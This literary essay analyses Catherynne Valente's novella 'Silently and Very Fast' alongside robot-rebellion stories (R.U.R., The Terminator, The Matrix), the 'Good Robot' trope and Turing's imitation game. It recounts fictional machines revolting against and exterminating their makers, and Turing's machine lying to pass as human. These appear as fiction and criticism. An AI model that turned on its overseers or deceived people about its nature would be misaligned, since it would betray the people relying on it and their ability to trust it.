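# Catherynne M. Valente's "Silently and Very Fast" and the stories people tell about AI

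## Robot stories before 2011 and the plot of the novella

"Silently and Very Fast" is a 2011 science fiction novella by the American writer Catherynne M. Valente. Its narrator, Elefsis, is a machine mind that began as the software running a family's house and has since lived inside the heads of that family's members, one generation after another. In the synopsis on her website, Valente describes it as a story that takes on "the folklore of artificial intelligence".

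That folklore consists mostly of two stories. In the rebellion story, artificial beings become conscious, resent their makers and turn on them. In the other, a machine serves people loyally and wishes only to be like them. Valente calls this machine the Good Robot. Both stories are much older than anything an engineer would call AI, and Valente assumes her readers know them.

### The rebellion story

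In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student named Victor Frankenstein brings a single creature to life and runs away from it the same night. The creature learns to speak by spying on a family through a gap in a wall, but people who see it scream or attack it. It asks Victor for a companion of its own kind. Victor starts making one, then tears it apart. The creature, which has already killed Victor's young brother, goes on to kill his closest friend and his bride. Later robot stories took the maker's guilt from the novel. Victor calls himself the true murderer, and a reader who has heard the creature's side will be inclined to agree.

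A century later, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek replaced the one wronged creature with a workforce. His play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, also introduced the word "robot". The cultural historian Jeffrey Schnapp, in *Let Robots Be Robots*, traces the word to *robota*, Czech for forced labour, and credits Čapek's brother, an artist, with coining it. In the play, a company on an island mass-produces robots from flesh rather than metal and sells them as cheap workers. They take over the world's labour, while human beings grow idle and stop having children. Then the robots revolt and kill everyone but one man, Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They cannot make more of themselves without their original formula, but the play ends with two robots, Primus and Helena, falling in love and Alquist blessing them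 as a new Adam and Eve.

The robots in *R.U.R.* share a grievance as a class. People put them to work rather than abandoning them, which is worse in a way, because the whole economy depends on that work continuing. The Scottish writer Hal Duncan, in Boomtron's *Would a Robot Love You?*, thinks the revolt is built into the idea of a robot. People want a servant that is automatic and also able to do anything. A machine that only follows rules will misunderstand some orders, but one that can work out what people mean has to take an interest in things and set priorities among them. Duncan argues that it is hard to see how such a machine could fail to have wants of its own, and it would then be a slave that knows it is one. This argument is about what people can imagine and doesn't show that a real machine would behave that way, but it does explain why writers keep arriving at the same plot.

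The screen versions that Valente's first readers grew up with turned the revolt into a war of extermination. In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence network becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat, and starts a nuclear war. Its machines then hunt the survivors. Hardly any of the earlier robots' grievance remains. *The Matrix* (1999) begins long after the machines have won. They keep human bodies in pods as a power supply and human minds in a simulated city. The remake of *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009) opens with a surprise attack by the Cylons, machines that humans built to work and fight for them. The Cylons destroy twelve inhabited worlds, and about fifty thousand people escape. But the series brings back Victor Frankenstein's guilt. Shortly before the attack, the ship's commander says in a speech that people cannot play God and then wash their hands of what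 they have made.

Worlds Without End's *RYO Review* of the novella names all three as examples of the story Valente is retelling, and adds that the plot of a slave turning on a master must be as old as slavery.

### Nishimura's objection and the machine that wants to be human

Makoto Nishimura, one of the first people to object to *R.U.R.*, did so by building a robot. He was a marine biologist at the imperial university on Hokkaido, the northern Japanese island where Valente's fictional family also lives. Schnapp reports that he attended the play's Tokyo premiere in 1923, and that it both moved and dismayed him. Nishimura accepted Čapek's picture of what industry was doing to people, but he rejected Čapek's robot. He reasoned that if a robot is a mirror of humanity, a writer who makes robots beasts of burden without feelings reduces people to the same thing.

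Nishimura's alternative was Gakutensoku, whose name means "learning from the laws of heaven". It was a seated giant, about three metres tall with its pedestal, with rubber skin over a metal skeleton. Compressed air, controlled by a rotating drum set with pegs, moved it so that its gestures and expressions changed slowly and smoothly. Nishimura wanted a friend and collaborator for humankind, something that showed people at their best. He presented it in September 1928 during the celebrations for the new emperor, Hirohito, and later took it to China and Korea. It vanished in the early 1930s.

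Gakutensoku could not learn anything, and Schnapp suspects that it was partly a fake. His main complaint is that Nishimura changed the robot's character from brute to sage but still made it a copy of a human being. Schnapp thinks this habit of treating robots as our doubles has produced bad robots ever since. He would rather people thought of robots as a varied group of "others" that work alongside us.

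The complaint applies with more force to the Good Robot, who wants only to be a better copy. The purest example is "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) by Isaac Asimov, the writer most responsible for the friendly robot in English. In it, a robot accepts death so that the law will recognise him as a man. For most viewers, however, the example is Data, the android officer of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994). Data is stronger and quicker than his crewmates but has no emotions. In the first episode he tells the first officer that he would gladly give up his advantages to be human, and the officer calls him Pinocchio. Over seven seasons he practises jokes, takes up painting and keeps a cat, and in the film *Star Trek Generations* (1994) he finally has an emotion chip installed.

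The series presents Data sympathetically, but as someone who lacks what his friends have. Nobody on the ship spends much time asking what a mind like his might want if it had never met them. Čapek's ending already contained the same assumption, since Primus and Helena earn the right to inherit the earth by falling in love, as people do. The two stories are more alike than they look. Worlds Without End notes that tales of machine revolt usually include a Good Robot or two who ask what tears are for, and that these robots often end up as scrap.

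### Valente and the publication of the novella

Valente came to science fiction from fantasy. She was born in 1979, took a degree in classics with an emphasis on ancient Greek, and lived for some years in Japan. By 2011 she was known, and had won several prizes, for fantasy based on folklore, including *The Orphan's Tales*, two books of nested stories, and *The Girl Who Circumnavigated Fairyland in a Ship of Her Own Making*, a children's novel. In 2006 she had jokingly coined the word "mythpunk" for the kind of thing she wrote. She had written only a few science fiction short stories. SF Encyclopedia's *Valente, Catherynne M* says that she had turned to the genre "only recently" and gives this novella as an example. The critic Cheryl Morgan, who had followed her earlier experiments, wrote that science fiction isn't an easy move for an expert in mythology, but that Valente had "cracked it"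 with this story.

*Clarkesworld*, an online magazine, published the novella in three parts from October to December 2011. WSFA Press, the small press of the Washington Science Fiction Association, published a limited hardcover of 127 pages on 14 October. In *Lois Tilton reviews Short Fiction, early December*, published in the trade magazine *Locus*, Tilton (2011) therefore complained that she had to read a serial and a reprint at once, but she still recommended the novella. A cheap ebook followed, and editors have since included the novella in several anthologies of robot stories and of the year's best science fiction.

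The novella's title is the last line of W. H. Auden's poem "The Fall of Rome", as a reader points out in the Goodreads discussion *"Silently and Very Fast" by Catherynne Valente*. Most of the poem describes an empire in decline, with its tax-defaulters and bored clerks, but the final stanza turns to huge herds of reindeer crossing miles of golden moss, far from Rome and its troubles. The novelist Ken Liu (2012), in *Silently and Very Fast*, a short post on that year's award nominees, found the novella "alien" in much the way the poem is. He also put "AI" in quotation marks when he described Elefsis, because he expected readers to doubt the label by the end.

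The novella won the 2012 Locus Award for best novella and was a finalist for the Hugo, Nebula, World Fantasy and Theodore Sturgeon awards. Kij Johnson's "The Man Who Bridged the Mist" won both the Hugo and the Nebula, though some readers' reviews wrongly credit Valente's novella with the Hugo.

### The plot in order of events

Valente opens the novella near its end, moves back and forth across five generations, and interrupts the plot with fairy tales and myths that Elefsis tells about itself. In chronological order, the events are roughly as follows.

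Cassian Uoya-Agostino, a rich and brilliant programmer on a future Hokkaido, writes software to manage her family's enormous house. Both the house and the program are called Elefsis. Cassian leaves the program's algorithms free to recombine and find their own solutions, and she extends it so that it can play with her five children, each of whom receives a jewel that connects to it. A playroom made of software is ordinary in this world, where most people already live in real and virtual places at once and might eat dinner in a real room while tasting better food in a virtual one.

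One daughter, Ceno, takes to it most. At eleven she is building Neptune as she pictured it before someone told her the facts, with ruins, warm starlight and a war between nymphs and walruses. Her jewel is a small crystalline computer that fits into a notch at the back of her head. When she removes it, a dormouse disappears from her playspace, and when she clicks it back in, the dormouse returns, paws first. She tinkers with the program, and it changes in response to her. In a Goodreads review of *Silently and Very Fast*, Jim (2012) quotes the narrator's account of when it first became somebody: "Wanting was the first thing I did."

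From then on Elefsis lives in Ceno, its first operator (the family member who carries it). The playspace grows into the Interior, a dream world the two share. Each can take any body there, which Valente calls a "dreambody", and they talk largely by changing shape. Elefsis might cover itself in orange flowers, for instance, because it has worked out that humans need vitamin C and that oranges must therefore mean happiness.

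When an operator dies, the jewel passes on, usually from parent to child. Ceno's goes to Seki, then to Ilet in the next generation, then to Ravan. Each transfer brings an update, in which the current Elefsis is lost and a new version wakes with the old one's memories and some gaps. After Ceno's death, Elefsis runs through the landscapes of the Interior calling for her. The family has trouble seeing this as grief. Nicholas Perez (2021), whose Goodreads review follows the deaths most closely, says that nobody mourned with Elefsis until Ravan died.

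Over the generations, Elefsis is a child, a parent, a sibling and a spouse to the people it lives in. Some of this is sexual, though the sex takes place between dreambodies and Valente doesn't describe it in detail. Several readers disliked it, and Jessica (2017) thought it was irrelevant to the subject and could be cut. That seems wrong, because the outside world can't forgive that closeness.

Ravan tries to correct Elefsis's habit of thinking of itself as a house. He wants it to say "hold hands" where it would say "hold kitchens". The book begins after he dies and someone hastily moves Elefsis to his younger sister Neva. Neva is the last of the family and never wanted the jewel. She tells Elefsis that she has always been "spare parts", and that the two of them are an arranged marriage. Elefsis lost memory in the move and cannot work out why it is in Neva or why she refuses it the uplink,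 a connection to the wider world and to any other machine minds that exist. Neva won't say. Tilton also keeps the secret, but calls it "devastating".

BookWithoutPics (2012) explains in *Silently and Very Fast* that a darker history was unfolding outside while the family explored the Interior, and that Elefsis only gradually comes to understand it. A participant in the Goodreads discussion infers that humans and machine superintelligences now mostly ignore each other, and that neither has exterminated the other, but that both find it intolerable for a person and a machine to grow into one another. Readers in the same thread disagreed about whether Elefsis had ever uplinked. One supposed that it had done so with Ravan and that Neva came to the rescue, while another thought it never happened.

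Readers agree more about the outcome. Ravan's death leaves Neva and Elefsis with no safe place on Earth, so they leave the planet. Neva, unlike Elefsis, cannot go on indefinitely. According to Perez, she doesn't want to lose Elefsis or leave it alone, so she stays asleep permanently in a glass coffin, like Snow White, alive and dreaming in the Interior. Jessica complains that by this point Valente has deliberately made it impossible to tell which of the two is human. Algernon (2012) quotes a message in which Elefsis greets a machine designated 976QBellerophon, offers it lessons, and asks whether it has a name and whether it has ever seen the sea on Earth.

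## Fairy tales and myths retold from the machine's side

People in the novella keep asking Elefsis, "Tell me a story about yourself, Elefsis." Joe Izenman (2011), reviewing *Silently and Very Fast* on Goodreads, reads the whole book as an answer to that request. Elefsis mostly responds with a fairy tale or myth that the reader already half knows, rebuilt around a machine. It has good reason to choose stories that it and the family both know, since the family used fairy tales to teach it about people, as Morgan points out.

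Its name, Elefsis, is the modern Greek form of Eleusis, the town near Athens where the Greeks celebrated the mysteries of the goddess Demeter. Algernon connects the name with the myth in which Demeter nurses a king's son there. She feeds him divine milk by day and lays him in the fire at night, and he grows faster than any mortal child. In the best-known version, his mother sees him in the flames and screams, and Demeter stops. Algernon takes this as a warning about parents who fear what a child might become. The novelist Foz Meadows (2012) also finds Demeter's daughter Persephone in the book, and compares the five jewels, only one of which enters a girl's body and changes her, to pomegranate seeds.

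### Inanna and Tammuz

The novella opens with an older story, the descent of the goddess Inana (usually spelled Inanna) into the underworld. In the Sumerian poem, translated in the Electronic Text Corpus of Sumerian Literature, she abandons her temples in one city after another, puts on her turban, wig and lapis beads, gathers seven divine powers and goes down among the dead. She dies there and the gods revive her, but she can leave only if someone takes her place, and demons follow her home to collect that person. In *Inanna and the Land of No Return*, Greene's modern verse retelling, she refuses to give them her weeping son. When she finds her husband, Dumuzi (later called Tammuz), drinking wine and enjoying himself, she tells the demons to take him.

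Valente keeps the plot but changes what the husband has done wrong. Her Tammuz has been sitting in Inanna's chair, in her clothes, wearing her "crown of being". Inanna throws him down, stamps on him and cuts him into two halves, Thought and Body. Thought will die, and Body will work for her "mutely and obediently" for the rest of its days. Elefsis then tells the reader that the story is about Elefsis.

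The Sumerian Dumuzi spends half of each year among the dead while his sister serves the other half. Valente instead divides Tammuz himself, leaving something that works and doesn't think. In a later speech about testing Elefsis, Neva admits that she has thought of replacing Elefsis with exactly that. In sentencing Tammuz, Inanna dwells on the chair, the clothes and the crown, as if his real crime were to show that somebody else could wear them. She doesn't accuse him of ruling badly. In this tale the owner does violence to the worker before anyone has rebelled.

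"The Crown of Being" (2012), a two-part essay on the sociology site The Society Pages, takes its title from this passage. The essayist pairs the passage with a remark by Donna Haraway, whose *A Cyborg Manifesto* argues against any firm line between organism and machine. Haraway wrote that cyborg writing is about surviving by taking hold of the tools to mark a world that has marked the writers as other. Myths are such tools, and Elefsis does more or less what Haraway describes by claiming the Tammuz story.

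### The Fairy of Otherness

In the Sleeping Beauty tale, a parent shares Inanna's fear of losing her place. In the Grimms' version, a king and queen long for a child and have a daughter. The king owns only twelve golden plates, so he doesn't invite the thirteenth of the country's wise women. She comes anyway and declares that the girl will prick her finger on a spindle and die. One of the guests changes death to a hundred years' sleep. The king orders every spindle in the kingdom burned, but he misses one, and the girl finds it at fifteen behind a little door in an old tower.

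In Valente's version the parent is humanity, which has ruled the earth for many years, not often wisely or well. Goodreads' *Silently and Very Fast Quotes*, a collection of passages copied out by readers, includes most of the opening. Humanity spends its days imagining how brilliant and loving its child will be, but at night it trembles, because the child might grow stronger than its parent and, since humanity made it, might have "the same dark places". Humanity cannot conceive, so it calls in wizards. Some people say a child was a terrible idea to begin with.

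A wizard eventually succeeds, and the christening follows. The tale particularly impressed Alix Heintzman, whose 2014 review for Worlds Without End, *"Silently and Very Fast," Or, Fairy Tales for the Sentient Robot*, reproduces the guest list. Humanity invites the Fairies of Self-Programming, Do-No-Harm, Tractability, Creative Logic, Elegant Code and Self-Awareness. The list reads like a specification for a clever but obedient product. Humanity forgets the Fairy of Otherness, or perhaps leaves her out on purpose.

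She comes forward, puts her hands on humanity's knee and pronounces the curse, which the Goodreads reviewer Jason (2013) quotes at length. Humanity will never truly love its child, only fear and envy it. Once the child becomes aware, it will "prick its finger upon your fear" and die. Valente has replaced the spindle with the parent's fear. A king can try to protect his child by burning the spindles, but it's much harder to see how humanity could get rid of its fear.

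Unlike the Grimms' uninvited guest, who delivers her curse and leaves, the Fairy of Otherness moves into the palace. She eats the bread, drinks the wine and whispers in everyone's ear, and everyone honours her because she speaks the truth. By making the wicked fairy truthful, Valente treats the difference between people and machines as real rather than as a misunderstanding that kindness would clear up. Humanity planned for every quality in the child except its otherness. People then complete the curse themselves by saying of it, "It is not like us."

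But at night humanity had feared the child's likeness to itself, imagining its own dark places in a stronger body. After the christening, it fears the child for being different. Valente doesn't reconcile the two fears, and people often hold both about machines, expecting them to be as greedy for power as a human tyrant and also to feel nothing a human would.

One wizard says the child is only sleeping. It keeps growing and exploring the borders of its world until it comes to a small, unlocked door. Something in it flips from 0 to 1, and it opens the door. Valente's child seems to wake this way, without a prince, whereas the girl in the Grimms' tower falls asleep because she opened her door.

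### The folktale of rebellion and the Parable of the Good Robot

Elefsis also tells the rebellion story, in a single paragraph. Mankind makes machines in his own likeness and uses them for pleasure and service. The machines have no soul, or no moral code, or else they can rewrite their own code. All of them, "down to the smallest calculator and air-scrubber", have a consuming desire for omnipotence. They rise up and destroy mankind, or enslave it. Elefsis then adds that this is a folktale people on Earth tell over and over again.

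The joke is that "obviously" introduces the machines' lust for power and "naturally" introduces the massacre, the two steps for which a listener might have wanted an argument. The teller doesn't know which defect the machines have, and offers a choice, but has no doubt about the ending. Valente tells the plot of *The Terminator* and similar stories in the rhythm of Genesis, rather than reworking a single source as she did with Sleeping Beauty.

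Valente keeps the Bible's rhythm for the Parable of the Good Robot, which people sometimes mix into the folktale to lighten it. One machine among the legions looks at everything human and calls it good. She wants people to mistake her for one of them and forget, even for a moment, that she has no soul. So she cripples herself by refusing to evolve or to acquire any ability that a human couldn't have, and she spends her whole working life in service. At the end she cuts out her heart and gives it to her god. She gets a reward but no love, since "Love is wasted on machines."

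The fairy tale closest to the parable is probably Hans Christian Andersen's "The Little Mermaid", whose heroine gives up her voice and walks in constant pain for a prince who marries someone else. Andersen pities the mermaid, while the teller of the parable seems to think the robot deserved her fate. The parable's lesson for a machine would be to stay small and expect nothing.

In the second part of "The Crown of Being", the essayist on The Society Pages applies the parable to *Star Trek*'s Data, whose wish to be human makes him bearable to the shipmates he outclasses. The wish leaves him "disarmed", because someone who looks up to your weaknesses is unlikely to use his strengths against you. The essayist adds that humans tell this story to other humans, and that it matters who is telling it. On this reading, the Good Robot could overpower us as the feared machine in the first story does,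 but it is too in love with us to ever do so.

*Silently and Very Fast by Catherynne M. Valente (2011) (read in 2019)*, a post by the blogger root, quotes another passage that supports the pairing. The passage describes illuminated pictures in rich blues, reds and purples. They show machine armies trampling people, mushroom clouds, and noble men and women facing down their "cruel and unjust artificial children". Among these battle scenes is the Good Robot, desperately asking what love is.

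Elefsis calls all this a folktale and never argues that it is false. That treats it as a story people repeat because it does something for them, rather than as a forecast to be judged by evidence and probabilities. It might flatter them, for example, or excuse how they treat their machines. Izenman thinks people are applying a much older plot, in which the young prince must replace the old king. He links this to the "monomyth", the single pattern that the scholar Joseph Campbell believed underlies hero stories everywhere, and quotes a line from the novella saying that nobody argues with the monomyth.

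That is a good reason not to count the story's familiarity as evidence, but no reason to think the story is false. Peasants had their own reasons for telling tales about wolves, but the wolves were real. To show that machines won't turn on people, Elefsis would have to talk about machines, particularly itself.

### The lion and the monster in the wood

Shortly after the pictures, in the passage that readers quote most, Elefsis says that it wants to be itself and not to be human. It then takes up what people say about it: "They think I am a lion, that I will chase them." Elefsis says that it "will not deny" having lions in it. It calls itself the monster in the wood, with wonders in its house of sugar, and says that there are parts of itself it doesn't yet understand. It then denies being a Good Robot, which is the only denial in the passage.

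Each of the animals and houses has a history in the book. The Society Pages quotes Elefsis on how its operators taught it to have a body. Its dreambody learned to run from lions, which were family members, including Neva, who had changed shape to chase it. Its lions therefore came at least partly from people. Elefsis also uses a lion to describe what it dreads most. In a passage that root copied, it calls the update that wipes out part of its memory "a lion running faster than I can run". People who take Elefsis for a lion feel roughly the same dread of it that it feels of being overwritten.

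The house of sugar comes from "Hansel and Gretel", where a witch uses it as bait for children. Elefsis really was a house, with a wonderful playroom. It drew in five children, and one of them ended up with Elefsis inside her skull. A hostile neighbour could tell the family's history as "Hansel and Gretel" without changing many facts, and Elefsis seems to know this.

Late in the book, in a passage from root, a band of "righteous humans" comes to the Shiretoko peninsula and burns down the family house, asking how a monster could have lived in the wood for so long without their knowledge. Elefsis has adopted their word, and by this point has already described itself to the reader as a monster in the wood. Algernon also links the wood to the future, quoting a parental voice that forbids a child to go into either, where "unhuman things thrive". A monster in that wood might simply be something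 that lives where its parents can't follow.

According to root, people in the novella tolerate the other, more powerful machine minds because those minds don't pretend or yearn to be people. They burn out the one that has lived most closely with humans. This undermines the Good Robot's plan. She expects people to accept her if she becomes enough like them, but in Valente's world becoming like people provokes them to attack.

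None of this is a promise of safety. Elefsis candidly says that it contains things that chase and that it can't vouch for all of itself. The novella also contains a plea for respect and pride, and for a little fear from those who love, because "love so often looks like fear". Valente could easily have won readers over at once with a harmless, slandered machine, but it would have been another Good Robot.

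The end of the passage is weaker. Elefsis dismisses the story of a robot who wants to be human as a distraction, and says that "Alive is alive" and that the only verb that matters is "to be". The Society Pages takes this to mean that sorting the human from the non-human is the wrong question. That may be right if the issue is who deserves respect. But someone worried about being chased wants to know whether the machine is dangerous, and knowing that something is alive, as a lion is, doesn't tell them whether it is safe.

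### Slaves and stock monsters

Valente's version of the rebellion folktale leaves out the machines' resentment. In Heintzman's summary of the same plot, the machines become self-aware and "rather resentful" before they rise. Valente's machines simply want power, and their years of service get half a sentence. If the plot goes back to slavery, as Heintzman believes, it has never been only a frightened owner's nightmare, because a slave could tell it as a warning or a hope. Valente's parody is fair to *The Terminator* but rather unfair to Čapek, whose robots in *R.U.R.* have good reason to revolt.

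Calling the story a folktale might even count in its favour, because people without power have used folktales to say what they couldn't say to a master's face.

Valente does deal with slavery, but in a different tale, the Inanna story. There, the living half of Tammuz works without speech or thought for the woman who cut him up, and he has as good a reason to revolt as anyone in Čapek. That story stops before any uprising, and the folktale has an uprising with almost no grievance behind it. Together, the two tales make something close to *R.U.R.* Elefsis never combines them, and it is mostly content to tell the rebellion story as a human delusion.

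Fairy tales may also be the wrong cure, since they have their own stock monsters and rarely tell the witch's side. Valente does tell it, but she then needs a new villain and casts humanity, first as a foolish, fearful parent and later as a mob with fire. "Humanity" in the Sleeping Beauty tale is as flat a character as "the machines" in the folktale. The family chapters partly correct this, because the humans Cassian, Ceno, Ravan and Neva each treat Elefsis quite differently. Liu also says that the tales only hint at or echo what happens in the real world of the book.

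Elefsis doesn't think anyone can do without stories. According to a line from the novella quoted on its Goodreads page, whoever cannot find a place inside a story is "not really alive at all". So when Elefsis rejects the part of Good Robot, it turns to fairy tales and chooses the lion, the monster and the witch's house. These parts are better because they leave room for wonder as well as danger, but human beings wrote them too. The main advantage of a fairy tale over the war film is that it is openly fictional. Readers don't take "Hansel and Gretel" for a prediction, and they know that the next teller may change the ending.

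### Samatar's tales for a robot

In Sofia Samatar's short story *Fairy Tales for Robots*, published in Lightspeed, a human chooses the tales. The narrator heads a robotics project at a place known only as the Institute. On the night before her robot first wakes, she records fifteen tales for it and hides them in a channel that will serve as its unconscious. The Institute treats this as a serious crime because it makes a product unpredictable. She wants to be "the last fairy at the christening", who softens the curse, unlike Valente's forgotten fairy, who lays it.

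Samatar keeps slavery in view throughout. The Institute stands in a valley where people once made fortunes from slave labour. In the Russian tale of Vasilisa, whose magic doll does all her chores, the narrator sees one girl split into a part that has the life and a part that does the work. Inanna divides Tammuz in nearly the same way. The narrator retells the Tar Baby story, in which a figure made of tar traps Br'er Rabbit by not responding to him, as one that people in the American South told when failing to respond to a master could get them killed. She sees the "two poles of robot being: work and revolt" in the golem of Prague, a clay servant who runs wild on the one day his rabbi forgets to give him orders. She says she isn't urging her robot to revolt, only that revolt is already in it, and in human beings too.

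She also admits that human stories about robots "deal in fear" and that she has to sift them for anything a robot could use. By morning she has changed her mind and decided that fairy tales always belonged to workers, to the enslaved, to children who think their dolls can talk, and so to robots. This answers the worry about stock monsters more directly than anything in Valente, because on this view the form never belonged to the masters.

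The robot lies silent in its box throughout. The tales its maker picks are full of her loneliness, her frightening father and her paper dolls, and she half knows she is projecting. She isn't sure the robot will be able to retrieve the tales. Elefsis received its stories from people in much the same way, but Valente's novella is set about two hundred years later, when the machine has had time to rewrite them.

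## Elefsis and the Turing test

Valente retells real history as a version of "Snow White". A woman sewing at her window in winter pricks her finger and makes a wish. In the Grimms' tale she wishes for a child as white as snow, as red as blood and as black as the window frame. Valente's woman asks for a mind like the winter, a spirit like the window and a heart like her wounded hand, and she has a son, the Prince of Thoughtful Engines. In his school hangs a mirror named Authority, which asks itself every day who is the wisest of all. It shows men in robes and wigs until one day it shows the boy, who types, "Can a machine think?" Stephen (2021) copied out this opening in his Goodreads review, and Meadows identifies the prince as Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science. "Snow White" suits Turing because he died of cyanide poisoning, with a half-eaten apple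 beside his bed. He died in 1954, two years after a British court convicted him over a relationship with a man.

The prince's question comes from the first line of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A participant in the Goodreads discussion noticed that Valente also took the titles of her second and third parts from the paper's section headings. Much of what Elefsis says about itself answers Turing or the people he was arguing with.

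### The imitation game and two objections

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another sends them typed questions to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. In the version now known as the Turing test, the machine pretends to be a person and competes with a real one.

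Typing hides the players' voices and bodies. Turing saw no reason to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest. The machine is also allowed to lie. In one of his sample dialogues, the player takes thirty seconds to add two numbers and gives a total off by a hundred. The delay and the error look like deliberate attempts to seem human.

Turing went on to answer nine objections, two of which are especially relevant to Elefsis. Ada Lovelace raised one in 1843, writing that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed but not built, had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing". Bell, in *The Argument*, a serial history of computing, treats her sentence as the start of a dispute that has continued ever since. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work hadn't simply grown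 from a seed a teacher had planted.

The other objection concerns consciousness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. He pointed out that we can't be sure other people think either, but we politely assume that they do. He admitted that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but he didn't believe anyone had to solve the mystery before playing the game.

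### How Elefsis learns

Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, rather than trying to program an adult mind directly. He thought a child's mind might contain so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He expected that if the machine went to school, the other children would make fun of it.

Children who like Elefsis teach it at home. Morgan regards this as Valente's answer to an old problem in AI research, how to train software to think like a person. Speculiction's *Review of Silently and Very Fast by Catherynne M. Valente* (2013) quotes one of the unusual lessons, in which a character promises to explain something first in language and then in symbols. The pupil must reply with "a symbol showing me what you think I mean". Because the pupil has to invent the symbol, this tests understanding better than asking for the right answer, which the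 pupil could have memorised.

In a passage that Jennifer (2020) quotes in her Goodreads review, a table fills with earth and sprouts a forest. Each fruit glitters with a map of how Ceno and Elefsis fit together. Ceno holds up her arms, and Elefsis drops leaves on her that turn into butterflies and cover her hands. In a scene that The Society Pages quotes, Elefsis and Neva even maintain their shared system this way, by gardening and scraping "viral aphids" off the flowers.

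Elefsis also learns by having bodies. Its dreambody knows how to mate and bear young. It also knows to eat as much fat, protein and sugar as it can in case lean times come. Seki sometimes turned himself into an animal and bit Elefsis, and Elefsis bit back. They had a litter of wild dogs, which Elefsis bore and Seki nursed. An essay on The Society Pages interprets this as learning from experience what a body is for. But lean times never seem to arrive in the Interior, and the lions there are relatives, so it is unclear whether Elefsis has learned what hunger and fear are or only the rules of a very good game about them.

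Turing's game begins with a man pretending to be a woman, and Valente's characters change sex as easily as they change shape. Elefsis calls one of its own bodies "neither male nor female but a third thing". Unlike Turing's players, who imitate to deceive, the family imitates to talk, and nobody in the Interior is fooled. When Neva appears as a man in feathers, Elefsis knows that this is Neva.

Ravan's lessons are closer to coaching for the test. He saw a problem of "self-image" behind "hold kitchens" and wanted Elefsis to say "hold hands" instead, and "put our heads together" rather than "put our parlors together". A player who offered to put parlors together would lose the imitation game at once, so the advice was sound if the aim was to pass. But when Ravan dies, Elefsis goes back to its own idiom and says, "My hearth is broken." By then it knows the human cliché, which is one letter away,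 but has a reason to prefer its own phrase. "My hearth is broken" means more, because a house with a broken hearth is cold and nobody can cook in it.

Elefsis also needed help recognising its feelings. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, a study of how novelists imagine alien and artificial minds, quotes its account of sensing a world of other personalities beyond the uplink. It wanted to swim there forever, and its dreambody turned white and burst into flame. Elefsis calls this the first feeling it ever had, and says Ilet "identified it for me as a feeling". In Matthews's reading, Elefsis longs for uplink first and turns to Ceno when it can't have that. The family's history suggests a different order, because Ceno carried Elefsis two generations before Ilet did. Elefsis wanted to talk to Ceno long before anybody told it that a want could be a feeling. Children are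 much the same until an adult tells them that they are angry or tired.

### Coded feelings and mimicry

Neva doesn't accept any of this as evidence. When Elefsis tries to describe its feelings, all she hears is the old line that a machine can't have any. Elefsis says she has missed the point. In the passage that opens the second half of the Society Pages essay, it asks her how a machine coded to give "a vast set of standardized responses" to people's faces, voices and words differs from an animal that evolved to "exhibit response b to input a" because doing so got it something it wanted from others.

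Elefsis makes the same case about chemistry in a passage that Jim quotes in his Goodreads review. Neva's body produces oxytocin and adrenaline and learns to associate them with being part of a couple. Elefsis's core receives synthetic equivalents and ties them to things it did. Elefsis says there is no difference. Izenman is reminded of a scene in Alan Moore's comic *Top 10*, in which a grieving woman tells her robot partner that its emotions are only programming, and the robot asks whether hers aren't programming too.

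The argument works well against the common objection that a feeling is false if something installed it. By that standard human feelings are false too, since evolution and parents installed them. Where a response came from can't settle whether anyone feels it. But the argument doesn't show that Elefsis has feelings. "Response b to input a" also describes a thermostat, or a person smiling at a boss they hate. Elefsis compares itself to humans using a description that leaves feeling out of both. Neva could accept the whole argument and still say that she knows from her own case that a feeling accompanies the oxytocin, and that she has no such knowledge about the synthetic kind.

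She would then be repeating Jefferson's objection, and Turing's answer would apply. Neva doesn't know this about Ravan either. She assumes it because he was built like her and behaved like her. Elefsis only behaves like her, so assuming the same of Elefsis is riskier, but not silly.

Elefsis underrates itself with that "vast set of standardized responses". In 1956, the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Such a machine would plainly not be thinking. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper, answers that the table would have to be astronomically large, so no real machine could store it and search it in time. Turing was offering a practical criterion for the world we live in, so he didn't need to rule out such a machine in every possible world. Elefsis doesn't behave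 like a table anyway, since nobody could have stored its orange flowers in advance.

Elefsis nevertheless worries about being a copyist. It defines worrying as "obsessive examination of one's own code", and in the lines that Worlds Without End quotes, it finds that it may never have done anything except "careful, exquisite mimicry". Then it thinks of the humans it copied and asks, "Have they?" The implied answer is no, and Heintzman agrees, calling people the cleverest copycats evolution has produced.

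This is Turing's reply to Lovelace in two words. It works as well for Elefsis as it did for Turing if the question is whether a copyist can produce anything new, because people learn to speak by imitation and go on to say things nobody has said before. It works less well for feelings. Babies howl with hunger before anyone shows them how, and only later learn the manners that go with being upset. Elefsis seems to have learned the manners first. Its best reply is its wish to talk to Ceno, the one thing it doesn't trace to a teacher. It says this wish may be all that is "truly myself".

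### Neva reverses the test

Elefsis calls the Turing test cruel because the result depends entirely on whether the machine *feels* intelligent to a human judge. The same participant in the Goodreads discussion adds that Turing never asks why a thinking computer would want to imitate a human, and suggests trying the test on an alien.

Turing saw part of this. He concedes that a machine might do something that should count as thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he calls the objection "a very strong one". He replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine can pass the test. Copeland concludes that passing may be enough to show thought but that failing shows nothing. Elefsis is right about people who treat failing as proof that a machine doesn't think, but Turing wasn't one of them. His test even protected the machine by having the answers typed, so that the judge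 couldn't hold its body against it. Elefsis never gets that protection, because every operator knows what it is.

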